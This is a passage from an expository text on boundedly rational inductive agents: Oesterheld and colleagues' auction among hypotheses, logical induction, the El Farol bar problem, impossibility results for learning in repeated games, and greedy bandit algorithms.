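Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the need for randomness by attaching a forecast to each recommendation. They define a *hypothesis* as a procedure that, for each decision, recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. In the example, the method that takes the largest number can promise 0.4 in even rounds and 0.9 in odd ones. The timid method can promise only 0.4 and 0.6 without overstating the reward. If the agent has tested the first method only in even rounds and has always received the promised reward, it can still see that this method is better in odd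 rounds.

### Two requirements on the agent

In each round, the agent chooses an option and gives an *estimate*, between 0 and 1, of the reward it will get. A hypothesis *outpromises* the agent in a round if its promise is higher than the agent's estimate. If this happens, the agent has to be able to show that the hypothesis is unreliable.

The agent learns whether to trust a hypothesis by testing it. A *test set* for a hypothesis is a set of rounds in which the agent took the option that the hypothesis recommended. The hypothesis's *empirical record* is the total reward from those rounds minus the total it promised. For example, if a hypothesis promises 0.8 in each of three tests and the rewards are 1, 0 and 1, its record is 2 − 2.4 = −0.4.

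A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two requirements.

- *No overestimation.* On average, its estimates must not exceed its rewards in the long run. The average difference may be above zero for any finite time, but any positive margin must eventually be too large for it.
- *Coverage.* If a hypothesis outpromises the agent in infinitely many rounds, its record in those rounds must fall without limit.

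Either requirement is easy to meet alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, but almost any hypothesis outpromises it. An agent that always estimates 1 is never outpromised, but it overestimates unless its rewards average 1. To meet both requirements, the agent has to earn about as much as it is promised by the hypotheses whose promises come true.

The standard is relative to a chosen set of hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues mention possible sets such as all computable hypotheses, all programs of up to eight megabytes, and all three-layer neural networks. The agent can ignore any hypothesis outside the set, even one that does much better than the agent.

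### An auction among hypotheses

An agent can meet both requirements by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account, which Oesterheld and colleagues call its *wealth*. It bids the reward it promises, or its whole wealth if that is less. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward the agent gets. Every hypothesis also receives a small *allowance*.

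Suppose the agent can take either a sure amount or a ticket that pays the next digit in a series of binary digits from far into the expansion of π. There are three hypotheses.

- "Boast" recommends the ticket and promises 0.9.
- "Ticket" recommends the ticket and promises 0.45.
- "Sure" recommends the sure amount and promises exactly that amount.

Each starts with a wealth of 0.9 and receives an allowance of 0.12/n after round n. The table lists bids and wealth in the order Boast, Ticket, Sure.

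| Round | Sure amount | Bids | Winner | Reward | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.90, 0.45, 0.40 | Boast | 0 | 0.12, 1.02, 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.12, 0.45, 0.40 | Ticket | 1 | 0.18, 1.63, 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.18, 0.45, 0.70 | Sure | 0.70 | 0.22, 1.67, 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.22, 0.45, 0.30 | Ticket | 0 | 0.25, 1.25, 1.15 |

Boast wins the first round, pays 0.9 and gets nothing back. It still promises 0.9 in the later rounds, but it can't afford to bid that much. Ticket loses 0.45 in the fourth round, but it gains 0.55 whenever the digit is 1, so its wealth tends to grow if half of the digits are 1. Sure always gets back what it pays.

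The no-overestimation requirement holds because no hypothesis's wealth can fall below zero. The total wealth equals the starting wealth plus all the allowances and rewards, minus all the winning bids, which are the agent's estimates. Since the total can't be negative, the agent's estimates can exceed its rewards by at most the starting wealth plus the allowances. After four rounds, the estimates in the table add up to 2.5 and the rewards to 1.7. The difference of 0.8 is well below the 3.45 that the hypotheses have received in starting wealth and allowances.

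This also works for an infinite list of hypotheses if the hypotheses start with no wealth and their allowances are small enough. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest giving the i-th hypothesis an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. Over 10,000 rounds, all the allowances add up to about 16, so the agent overestimates by at most 0.0016 a round on average.

The coverage requirement holds because each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity. Suppose a hypothesis keeps outpromising the agent but stops winning auctions. Its allowances accumulate until its wealth exceeds 1, and from then on it can bid everything it promises. The next time it promises more than the agent's estimate, it would have to win, which contradicts the assumption. So the agent tests it infinitely often.

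Whenever the hypothesis outpromises the agent, its wealth must be below 1, because it cannot afford to bid its full promise. But the total allowance it has received grows without limit over time, and it can only have lost that money by paying more in bids than it got back in rewards. Its record must therefore fall without limit.

### How the agent learns what a digit is worth

The standard can now explain the judgement that a ticket on a remote digit of π is worth about a half. In each round, the agent again chooses between such a ticket and a sure amount x, which varies.

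The first hypothesis to consider recommends the sure amount and promises x. Every test yields exactly x, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 and doesn't fall without limit. The coverage requirement then implies that it outpromises the agent only finitely many times. The agent's estimate is therefore at least x from some round on.

Another hypothesis recommends the ticket and promises 0.49. If half of the digits in its test rounds are 1, it gains 0.01 per test on average, and its record rises without limit. So it too can outpromise the agent only finitely often, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same is true for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. In the long run, the agent's estimate is therefore at least x and at least any given number below 0.5.

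Because the agent does not overestimate, its rewards must on average be as high as these estimates. If it can't predict the digits, the ticket earns it only 0.5 on average. To earn enough, it has to take the ticket when x is below 0.5 and the sure amount when x is above 0.5.

Suppose the sure amount x alternates between 0.3 and 0.7. The agent must average at least (0.5 + 0.7)/2 = 0.6. Always taking the ticket or always taking the sure amount averages 0.5. The agent can average 0.6 only by taking the ticket when x is 0.3 and refusing it when x is 0.7, so it must do this in all but a vanishing share of rounds. If x got closer and closer to 0.5, the agent could keep making the wrong choice, but it would lose less and less with each mistake.

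The agent takes the sure 0.6 over the ticket because the hypotheses that predicted a reward above 0.6 for the ticket lost their money. In this argument, the agent never assigns the digit a probability. It learns from the rewards it receives, whereas a logical inductor has to wait for a proof of each digit.

### Guaranteed payoffs and payoffs that look random

Two theorems extend the two halves of this argument to other decisions. Both apply to agents that cover every *efficiently computable* hypothesis, meaning every one that a program can compute within a set time limit, which may increase with the round number.

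The theorem on guaranteed payoffs applies to a series of decisions if a quick program can always identify an option and a minimum reward for taking it. In the long run, the agent's average reward is then at least the average of these minimums. Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this as protection against schemes for extracting money. For example, if declining a set of bets leaves the agent with 0.5 and accepting them is sure to leave it with 0.42, an agent that meets the standard learns to decline.

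However, the protection applies only to the average loss. An agent that accepted the bets in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would do so 100 times in the first 10,000 rounds and lose 8 in total. Its total losses would eventually exceed any limit, but it would still meet the standard because its average loss per round would go to zero. Logical induction is stricter in this respect because its criterion applies to total losses.

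The theorem on random payoffs relies on a definition of *algorithmic randomness*, meaning randomness relative to an agent with limited computing time. Oesterheld and colleagues use a definition that goes back to the mathematicians Richard von Mises, Abraham Wald and Alonzo Church. A sequence of payoffs is random with a mean of 0.5 if its average tends to 0.5 on every infinite set of rounds that a program can select in advance within the time limit. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … averages 0.5 overall but isn't random, because a program that selects the even rounds gets only 1s. The definition also allows the mean to change from round to round.

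According to the theorem, if an option's payoffs are random in this sense and a quick program can calculate their means, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of those means. The payoffs have to look random to programs with as much computing time as the agent uses, not just to the hypotheses, because the agent's own auction decides which rounds are tests. If the auction somehow tested the ticket only when the digit was 0, the hypothesis that promised 0.49 would look unreliable. It is still a conjecture that the digits of π are random in this sense.

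The definition is fairly weak. Jean Ville showed in 1939 that a sequence can pass all such selection tests even though, at every point, at least half of the terms so far are 1s. In real coin tosses, the lead would keep changing. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore also prove a version for a definition by Claus-Peter Schnorr, in which a gambler bets on each digit at even odds. The digits are random if no gambler can make an unlimited amount of money without borrowing, using a program that runs within the time limit to choose the bets.

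The proof turns a mistake by the agent into a winning strategy for a gambler. Suppose the agent kept rejecting the hypothesis that promises 0.45 for the ticket. Its tests would have to keep showing that fewer than 45% of the digits were 1. If 55% of the digits were 0, a gambler who staked 5% of his money on 0 in each test would double it about every 185 tests. By Schnorr's definition, he can't keep doing this if the digits are random, so the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis.

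For genuinely random payoffs, such as lottery tickets with independent draws, the theorem holds with probability 1. If a quick program can calculate the expected payoffs, the agent does at least as well as if it had always taken the lottery with the highest one. Its behaviour comes to match what expected utility theory prescribes, although it doesn't follow the theory's rule.

### How much computing time the agent needs

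Oesterheld and colleagues introduce hypotheses gradually so that the agent doesn't have to run infinitely many in each round of the auction. A hypothesis with no wealth can't win, so the agent can leave it out until that hypothesis receives its first allowance. If only the first n hypotheses on the list receive allowances in round n, the agent has at most n to run.

The list can also grow much more slowly than this. Suppose a program can list all the hypotheses, and each one's computing time in round t is at most some constant times g(t). Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent can then cover all of them in time proportional to g(t) × q(t), where q can be any function that goes to infinity, however slowly, as long as the agent can compute it quickly enough. The agent therefore needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses it judges.

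The agent needs this extra time, at least if in infinitely many rounds it has more than one option and estimates a reward below 1. Suppose an agent could cover every hypothesis that runs within a time limit while keeping to the same limit itself. One of those hypotheses would run the agent's own program to find out what the agent will choose, then recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. When the agent has only one option or already estimates 1, the hypothesis would promise 0.

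This hypothesis outpromises the agent infinitely often, but the agent never tests it because it never takes the option the hypothesis recommends. Even if the recommendations are terrible, the agent has no test results to show that they are, so it has failed to cover the hypothesis, which contradicts the assumption.

The argument resembles Turing's proof about the halting problem and shows that no agent can properly test every method as powerful as itself. If the hypotheses are all the computable ones, with no time limit, no program can be an agent that covers them.

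### How long the learning can take

Exponential weighting has a bound for 10,000 rounds. The auction has a bound on overestimation, but no similar bound on how long the agent may take to learn from a good hypothesis. With the suggested allowances of 1/(n × i²), the tenth hypothesis would need about 3 × 10^21 rounds to save enough for a bid of 0.5, unless it first won some auctions with lower bids.

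Allowances that shrink more slowly let new hypotheses bid sooner. If the i-th hypothesis gets 1/(√n × i²) in round n, the tenth can bid 0.5 after about 660 rounds. But the allowances over 10,000 rounds then add up to about 327 instead of 16, so the agent could overestimate by as much as 0.033 a round. A designer has to weigh testing new hypotheses sooner against letting bad ones waste more of the agent's time.

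Even these larger allowances do little for hypotheses far down the list. If the list orders programs by length, a program only 30 bits long could be in about the billionth place, and it would need some 6 × 10^34 rounds to save 0.5. Putting plausible hypotheses first helps, but the designer then needs some idea of which ones are plausible, much as a Bayesian needs a prior.

The standard also differs from low regret in allowing an agent to reject a method that would earn more than the agent does, if that method overpromises. Suppose a method would earn 0.8 in every round but promises 0.9. It falls short by 0.1 in each test, so the agent may reject it forever, even while earning only 0.6. The agent does better only if the set also includes a hypothesis that makes the same recommendations and promises no more than 0.8. A large set of programs will include one, but a short list of methods might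 not.

Exp4 therefore seems the more useful of the two for an agent with a short list of methods and a source of random numbers, because its guarantee applies after a known number of rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can nearly always make random choices that their surroundings can't predict, but object that a theory of rational choice shouldn't depend on this. They also object that when an agent's payoffs depend on its own choices, keeping regret low can require it to earn less.

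They also leave open whether a stronger version of their standard could require coherent estimates, as logical induction does in the limit. The auction produces only one estimate per round, for the option the agent takes, and the two requirements make estimates for related bets consistent only as far as the rewards enforce it.

### Rewards that come later

Under the theory, the agent should get the highest reward it can in the current round, whatever the effect on later rounds. Suppose that in a normal year a farmer can either sell the whole harvest for 0.6, or sell part of it for 0.4 and keep the rest as seed. If she keeps seed, the next year is also normal. If she sells everything, she earns 0.1 the next year whatever she does, and the year after that is normal again. Selling everything whenever possible, as the theory requires, earns her an average of 0.35 a year, while keeping seed every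 year earns her 0.4.

A farmer who met the standard would eventually sell everything in nearly all normal years. The hypothesis that recommends this and promises 0.6 in normal years never fails a test, so her estimate in those years must rise to 0.6. She can avoid overestimating only by earning 0.6, which she can't do if she keeps seed. The standard therefore rules out keeping seed, even though that is the better policy. It suits decisions like the bets on π, where one round's choice doesn't change what is available in the next. It also assumes that the agent survives its tests, though some options do damage that no later reward can repair.

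The theory seems to have had little published follow-up since 2023. *The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, an informal forum note that draws on work with Sam Eisenstat, considers how to extend the auction to plans with several steps. If hypotheses bid separately for each step, another bidder can interrupt a plan by paying slightly more for one essential action. The agent could instead sell a whole sequence of actions together with the rewards that follow, but then it has to decide whether the owner must resell to a higher bidder.

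If owners can refuse, a hypothesis that earns a lot early can buy long stretches of the future cheaply and use the income to keep better bidders out. If they can't refuse, the auction has what the note calls the Hyena problem. Suppose the agent takes an action on day 1, someone tosses a fair coin on day 2, and the agent receives 15 for heads or 5 for tails on day 3. The action earns 10 on average, so a sensible bidder should be willing to pay up to 10 for it.

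But another bidder can wait for the toss. If the coin lands heads, that bidder buys the contract for slightly more than 10 and collects 15; otherwise it buys nothing. The original owner now gets about 10 for heads and 5 for tails, so it should bid no more than the average, 7.5, on day 1. If another action is sure to earn 8, the agent will take that one and earn 2 less on average.

The owner could protect itself by setting a separate resale price for each result of the toss, 15 for heads and 5 for tails. Every bidder would then have to track many details that don't affect which action is best. The note suggests a separate market could forecast such details, but that market would need some incentive to forecast the ones that matter for the agent's decisions. If its forecasts were tied too closely to the auction, the agent might again explore too little, because nobody sees the rewards that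 untaken actions would have brought.

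## Facts that depend on the agent's own choice or on other reasoners

The auction among hypotheses uses only the rewards of options the agent has taken. With bets on digits of π, this wastes information, since anyone can later compute what an untaken ticket was worth. But sometimes an option's payoff depends on whether the agent takes it, or on what other people expect the agent to do. In those cases, an agent that asks what the untaken option would have paid can make serious mistakes.

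### The adversarial offer

Oesterheld and colleagues use the name Simplified Adversarial Offer for the earlier example of an option that contains a reward only if the agent turns it down. We can picture it as a plain box that holds 0.5 and a trick box that holds 1 if the agent's program chooses the plain box and 0 otherwise.

As before, an omniscient agent that knows it will take one box should switch to the other. So no deterministic program can both know its own output and always take the better box.

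The problem remains if the agent is unsure of its own choice. If its credence that it will choose the plain box is p, the trick box has an expected utility of p. The agent therefore prefers the trick box when p is above 0.5 and the plain box when p is below 0.5, which in each case is the box it thought it was less likely to choose. When p is exactly 0.5, the two boxes look equally good and the theory doesn't recommend either.

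The reward-learning agent does better because it never has to predict its own choice. A hypothesis that recommends the plain box and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always right, so the agent must learn to earn at least 0.5 on average, as it did with the sure amounts in the bets on π. The trick box is empty whenever the agent opens it, so the share of rounds in which the agent chooses it must shrink toward zero.

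After each of those rounds the trick box held 1, but the agent could not have collected it, because the box would have been empty if the agent had chosen it. By the usual measure of regret, the agent still missed 0.5 in each round.

### The price of an act that nobody takes

The agent could also use a logical inductor to forecast its payoff given each act, then take the act with the highest forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues rejected this approach because of a problem that Garrabrant raised in 2017.

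Suppose an agent can take either 5 or 10 units of money every day. A forecast of the payoff "given that the agent takes 10" works like a bet that the market cancels if the agent takes 5. Suppose also that one trader starts with most of the market's money and bets that taking 5 pays 5 and taking 10 pays almost nothing. The agent believes the resulting prices and takes 5. The trader's bet on 5 is accurate, and the market cancels its bet on 10, so the trader loses nothing and can repeat both bets the next day. Traders who know that taking 10 pays 10 can't profit, because the market cancels their bets too. Some logical inductors therefore lead the agent to take 5 forever.

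The reward-learning agent can't get stuck like this. If it expected a reward of only 5, it would have to test a hypothesis that recommends taking the 10 and predicts a reward of 10, and every test would succeed.

The usual remedy for the logical inductor is exploration, in which the agent takes each act at random at least 1% of the time. Bets on taking 10 are then settled about once in a hundred days. The trader who priced 10 at almost nothing keeps losing money, and the agent eventually takes 10 on about 99% of days.

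Exploring does little harm in this example but could do a lot if one of the acts were ruinous. An agent that takes a ruinous act with probability 1% at each decision has a 99% chance of taking it at least once in 500 decisions.

Random exploration can also mislead. Suppose that, besides the 5 or 10 it takes, the agent receives a bonus of 100 times the probability that a good forecaster gave to its taking 5. If it takes 5 on 99% of days, it usually gets 5 + 99 = 104. On the rare days when it takes 10 at random, the forecaster has still given 5 a probability of 99%, so the agent gets 10 + 99 = 109. The agent learns that taking 10 yields more and switches. The forecaster soon learns to expect 10, and the agent ends up with about 10 + 1 = 11 a day. Its experiments measured the payoff from taking 10 when the forecaster expected 5, which it can't keep getting once it takes 10 regularly.

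Oesterheld and colleagues make a similar objection to requiring low regret, using a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which the payoffs depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. If the agent takes option A with probability p, A is worth 1/4 + p/2 and option B is worth p/4 more. An agent that always takes A gets 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, because B would then be worth 1. An agent that always takes B has no regret but gets only 0.25, so minimising regret means giving up two thirds of the reward from always taking A.

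Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem. Some would take B because, whatever the prediction was, B is worth at least as much as A. Oesterheld and colleagues' standard favours A, at least for an agent that doesn't choose at random, because taking A always delivers the 0.75 promised by a hypothesis that recommends it. Oesterheld and colleagues object to theories that count an agent as irrational unless it randomises, but they don't forbid random choices. They conjecture that a logical inductor that explores could be used to build an agent that meets their standard.

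### The El Farol bar

Other people can make a forecast defeat itself, as the trick box does. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) bases an example on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe with Irish music on Thursdays. Each week, 100 people decide whether to go. They can't consult each other, and they know only how many came in earlier weeks. The evening is pleasant if fewer than 60 people come, so each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 and stays at home if they expect more.

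If all 100 people deduced that 40 would come, they would all go, and if they all deduced that 80 would come, none would. Their forecasts therefore have to differ, but the past figures support many forecasts, and a person has no way of knowing which ones the others are using.

Arthur simulated people who use rules of thumb. He wrote several dozen simple predictors and gave each person a random set of, say, 6, 12 or 23. This assignment is the only random step. Suppose the last five attendances were 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. One predictor repeats last week's figure and forecasts 35. Another mirrors that figure around 50 and forecasts 65. Others use two-week or five-week cycles and forecast 22 or 76. Each person acts on whichever of their own predictors has recently been most accurate. After each evening, everyone learns the attendance and updates the accuracy records of all their predictors, including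 the ones they didn't use.

Attendance kept fluctuating, but its average always converged to 60. Arthur reports that this happened with different types and numbers of predictors. Regular cycles soon disappeared. If the bar was full every third week, people whose best predictor was based on this cycle stayed at home on those evenings, which ended the cycle.

Arthur explains the average by supposing that, for a long time, 70% of people used predictors that forecast attendance above 60. Only about 30 people would then come each week. Predictors that forecast about 30 would become the most accurate, and the people who switched to them would start going. If the bar were usually overcrowded, predictors with high forecasts would become more accurate, and the people who switched to them would stay home. He admits that this argument is hard to turn into a proof.

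He also found that, on average, 60% of the predictors in use forecast attendance below 60 and 40% forecast above. Each person goes exactly when their current predictor forecasts fewer than 60, so the 60% share is the same fact as the average attendance of 60, not separate evidence that the system organises itself.

Attendance can also average 60 when many evenings are bad. If it alternated between 40 and 80, an average of 20 people a week would have a pleasant evening. If the same 59 people went every week, all 59 would. This arrangement would be stable, because anyone who joined the 59 would make the bar crowded. But there are an enormous number of ways to choose the 59, and the people have no way to agree on one.

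Everyone could also attend with the same probability. If a crowded evening is as bad as a pleasant one is good, that probability is about 0.59, and attendance usually falls between 50 and 70. So Arthur's problem has a solution that people could deduce if they all knew each other's tastes and trusted each other to follow it. In his simulation, agents reach a similar average attendance without that knowledge.

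The result depends on people having different predictors. Arthur notes that if every predictor always forecast fewer than 60, all 100 people would go every week. If all 100 people had the same set of predictors, they would all follow the same one, and attendance would always be 0 or 100. He expected much the same behavior if people could invent new predictors, but he didn't test this.

In 1997, Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang generalized the problem into the *Minority Game*, as Arthur notes in *The El Farol Bar Problem*. An odd number of players repeatedly choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. As in the bar problem, any forecast that most players share is wrong.

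### Open-minded players who still miss the truth

People who reasoned perfectly might learn to predict each other. Game theorists have studied this for players who start with credences about each other's strategies, update them by Bayes' rule, and always choose a best reply. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such players learn to predict each other if each starts with some credence, however small, in the strategy the other is actually using. Their play then comes to resemble a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's.

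Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, shows that in many games players can't satisfy this condition just by keeping an open mind. The example in his 1996 draft is Matching Pennies. In each round, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the mismatcher if the coins match, and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal probabilities in every round.

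Suppose each player thinks the other always shows heads, always shows tails or tosses a fair coin every round, and gives each possibility a credence of one third. If the mismatcher shows heads in the first round, the matcher's credence in "always heads" rises to two thirds, so the matcher should show heads next. One best strategy for the matcher is to keep showing whatever the mismatcher showed first. Similarly, the mismatcher can do best by always showing the opposite of what the matcher showed first.

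If both happen to start with heads, the matcher shows heads forever and the mismatcher shows tails forever, so the matcher loses every round after the first. Once the matcher has seen both heads and tails, it has ruled out "always heads" and "always tails" and is certain that the mismatcher is tossing a coin. Even a thousand tails in a row won't change this, because it gives every other possibility zero credence.

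The mismatcher's real strategy, "show the opposite of the matcher's first coin", was not on the matcher's list. Both players could add such strategies to their lists, but a best reply to the longer list would be more complicated and would again be missing from it.

Nachbar proves that this happens with any list that is *neutral*. Roughly, a neutral list doesn't depend on the payoffs and treats both players and all their options alike. If it contains a strategy, it also contains trivial variants, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped, and at least one of its strategies doesn't use randomness. The list of all strategies that a finite computer program can carry out is neutral.

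According to the theorem, no beliefs can ensure both that the players learn to predict each other whenever both use strategies on the list and that each player has a best strategy on the list. This holds in Matching Pennies however much the players care about future rounds. It also holds in every two-player game where neither player has a strategy that is always at least as good as the alternatives, if the players care little enough about the future.

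The proof for Matching Pennies assumes that both conditions hold and that the matcher's best strategy, s, uses no randomness. The mismatcher could then work out what s will do next and always show the opposite. That strategy is a trivial variant of s, so it is on the list, and the matcher would learn to predict it. But a matcher who foresaw losing every round would do better by tossing a coin, which wins half the time, so s is not a best strategy. Letting s be random doesn't avoid the contradiction, because a random strategy can be best only if every non-random strategy it might turn into is equally good, and at least one of these is on the list.

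Putting every possible strategy on the list doesn't help either. For any method of predicting the next coin, there is a strategy that always shows whichever side the method assigns the lower probability. Against that strategy, the method's probability is wrong by at least one half in every round.

Players who start with the right beliefs can be in equilibrium from the first round. Nachbar's theorem shows that caution alone doesn't give them those beliefs. Nachbar doesn't claim that players will fail, or even that they are likely to. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extends the theorem to more general beliefs.

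More recently, *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) argues that the theorem's condition is too strong, and that players need to be able to learn only the strategies that would be optimal, not every strategy on the list. Under this weaker condition, Bayesian players can learn to reach equilibrium in a class of games that includes coordination games, where both players want to make the same choice. The weaker condition seems reasonable, since players don't need to prepare for an opponent whose strategy would never be optimal. But it doesn't guarantee that every open-minded player will succeed. Two players with the three-strategy beliefs above could still fail to coordinate forever if each copies what the other did first.

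### Rational players who cannot predict each other

Nachbar assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) drop that assumption and get a stronger result, which holds whatever the players believe at the start and however they learn.

In their example, the players of Matching Pennies win treats instead of money. The winner might get an ice cream, a milk shake, a Coke or a bag of chips, depending on which sides of the coins the players show, and neither player knows exactly how much the other likes each treat. In the general version, every payoff differs from its usual value by a small random amount, drawn once before play begins. Each player knows only their own payoffs and the distribution from which the other payoffs were drawn. The players are perfectly rational and learn only from the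 actions they observe.

Foster and Young prove that if the random amounts are small enough, with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other. In their definition, a player learns to predict if the average squared error of the player's forecasts goes to zero. The forecasts are probabilities, so a player can learn to predict an opponent who tosses a coin. Play also never comes close to a Nash equilibrium, except perhaps in a share of rounds too small for lasting success.

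The proof is simplest for players who care only about the current round. Suppose both forecast accurately. If the matcher is certain to show heads, the mismatcher foresees this and shows tails, but then the matcher should have foreseen that and shown tails too. The same argument applies to any other pair of definite choices. So at least one of them must choose at random, and a rational player does that only when both options have exactly the same expected utility.

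Such exact ties almost never happen. Suppose the matcher gets 1 + w for matching on heads, 1 for matching on tails and −1 otherwise, and forecasts that the mismatcher will show heads with probability q. Showing heads has expected value q(2 + w) − 1, and showing tails has expected value 1 − 2q. These are equal only if w = 2/q − 4. If q is 0.49, w must be exactly 4/49, or about 0.082.

After n rounds there are 4^n possible histories of play, and a given learning rule produces one forecast from each, so only finitely many values of w can make the matcher indifferent in the next round. Since w comes from a continuous distribution, the probability that it equals one of them is zero. This is true in every round, so with probability 1 the matcher is never indifferent. The same argument applies to the mismatcher, so they can't both be forecasting accurately.

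Players who care about the future are harder to analyse, because they might settle into predictable patterns enforced by threats. Foster and Young rule this out using the fact that one player's gain is nearly the other's loss. Either player can average about zero by tossing a coin, so if both forecast accurately, neither can expect much more than zero. But if one player were almost certain to show heads, the other could profit. Both players must therefore randomise for many rounds in a row. This again requires an exact tie, now between long sequences of choices, which has probability zero.

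The result relies heavily on perfect rationality. A player who prefers one option by even a billionth of a unit must choose it every time. The theorem doesn't rule out success for players who randomise whenever two options are nearly equal, which loses them almost nothing. It also doesn't show that the players' behaviour would look disorderly to someone else.

Foster and Young describe *fictitious play*, in which each player assumes that the other will show heads as often as in the past and chooses a best reply to that assumption. In Matching Pennies, the long-run frequencies converge to half heads and half tails, as in equilibrium. But neither player chooses at random, and each keeps forecasting roughly even odds when the other is about to make a definite choice. Similarly, in the El Farol simulation, average attendance is predictable, but each person needs to forecast attendance on a particular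 night.

### Reward-learning agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Two agents of the kind Oesterheld and colleagues describe don't need to predict each other to meet the standard. In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, each player either cooperates or defects. Suppose each gets 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore gets 0.25 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the usual advice is to defect if they play only once or care only about the current round.

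Two identical reward-learning agents that make no random choices and always see the same information will always make the same choice, so each earns 0.75 by cooperating and 0.25 by defecting. A hypothesis that pairs a recommendation to cooperate with a predicted reward of 0.75 never fails a test. Each agent must therefore learn to earn at least 0.75 on average, which it can do only by cooperating in nearly every round. Neither agent ever receives the reward of 1 for defecting against a cooperator.

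Oesterheld and colleagues prove a *folk theorem* that extends this to agents that aren't identical. The best payoff a player can guarantee here with a single fixed choice is 0.25, because a defector gets at least 0.25 and a cooperator might get nothing. Under the theorem, for any mixture of outcomes in which both players average more than their guaranteed payoffs, there are two agents that meet the standard and play a mixture as close to it as desired.

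As an example of cooperation, suppose each agent always estimates that it will get 0.6. In 96% of rounds, chosen at random, both cooperate and neither tests anything. In the other 4%, one agent tests hypotheses while the other defects. Each agent tests hypotheses that recommend defecting in 1% of rounds and those that recommend cooperating in another 1%.

Both agents meet the two requirements of the standard. Each averages about 0.735, so an estimate of 0.6 isn't too high. A hypothesis outpromises the agent only if it promises more than 0.6. In each test, it earns 0.25 if it recommends defecting, because the other agent defects too, and nothing if it recommends cooperating. It therefore falls short of its promise by at least 0.35 per test, so its record falls without limit and the agent may reject it.

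In the usual folk theorems for repeated games, players cooperate because they fear later punishment from the other player. These agents ignore later rounds. Their cooperation is stable because each has only ever defected when the other was defecting too.

If an agent instead tested defection at its own random times, the other would usually be cooperating, and defecting would earn close to 1. A hypothesis that recommended defecting and promised 0.9 would build up a good record, so the agent would have to raise its estimate to 0.9 and defect to earn it. Once both agents had learned to defect, each would earn about 0.25. Oesterheld and colleagues note that fictitious play and regret-minimising methods always end in defection in this game.

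The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible, but not that two agents built separately will achieve it. In the proof, both agents follow a shared schedule in which one agent defects exactly when the other is testing. Identical agents coordinate their tests without arranging it, but agents built separately might not. Levine describes a different way for programs to cooperate in a single round. Each program reads the other's code and cooperates if it can prove that the other will.

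Many other outcomes are just as compatible with the standard. The agents can come as close as desired to any of these:

| Pattern of play | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| They take turns defecting while the other cooperates | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both cooperate in 40% of rounds, and only the first defects in 60% | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Both cooperate in 10% of rounds and both defect in 90% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

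In the third row, the second agent would earn more by defecting whenever the first agent cooperates. But if it only tests defection while the first agent is defecting, it never learns this.

The guarantee is even weaker in Matching Pennies. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, any fixed choice can lose, so the guaranteed payoff is 0. Two agents could both meet the standard while one won only about 1% of rounds. That agent would win half the rounds if it tossed a coin that its opponent couldn't predict. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the frequencies of their agents' choices ever converge to an equilibrium.

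## When outcomes fail to correct a wrong guess

In the last example, an agent never learned that defecting would have a higher payoff, because it tested defection only in rounds when the payoff from defecting was low. Outcomes can correct a wrong guess only if the agent sees something that depends on whether the guess is right, and some agents never do, no matter how many choices they make.

### Options that look worse than they are

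Suppose an agent chooses in every round between a certain reward of 0.6 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. The agent believes the gamble gives only 0.5 on average, so it takes the certain reward. It gets exactly the 0.6 it expected, so it has no reason to change its mind. Over 10,000 rounds it earns 6,000 instead of about 9,000.

In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) work out when this can happen to a *greedy* agent, which always takes the option that looks best on the data so far. They call a false account of the payoffs a *decoy* if the option it ranks first pays what the account says, but another option pays more. "The sure amount pays 0.6 and the other option pays 0.5" is a decoy, because an agent that believes it takes only the sure amount and never tests the false claim about the other option.

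If the agent's possible accounts include a decoy, a greedy agent has some chance, possibly very small, of getting stuck forever. If there are finitely many accounts and none is a decoy, its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. For example, an agent that knew the two average payoffs added up to 1.5 could infer from the sure 0.6 that the other option pays 0.9 on average. But as Slivkins and colleagues point out, almost any sensible method would succeed in such an easy case.

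Even an agent that tries the option may give up on it too early. Suppose it tries the option once, then keeps taking it as long as the option's average payoff is at least 0.6. The first try pays nothing with probability 0.1, and the agent then never goes back. Failures soon after the first try can also pull the average below 0.6, so the agent ends up taking the sure amount forever about 20% of the time. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes proofs that greedy agents can fail like this with substantial probability even if they start with many samples of each option, and that the same is true of Bayesian agents.

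An uncorrected wrong guess matters more the longer the agent goes on choosing. A 20% chance of losing 0.3 every round means an average loss of about 1.2 over 20 rounds, but 600 over 10,000. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) argues that the method with the best guarantee for an endless future need not be the best for a limited number of rounds. It studies greedy methods that a designer can tune to abandon options more or less quickly.

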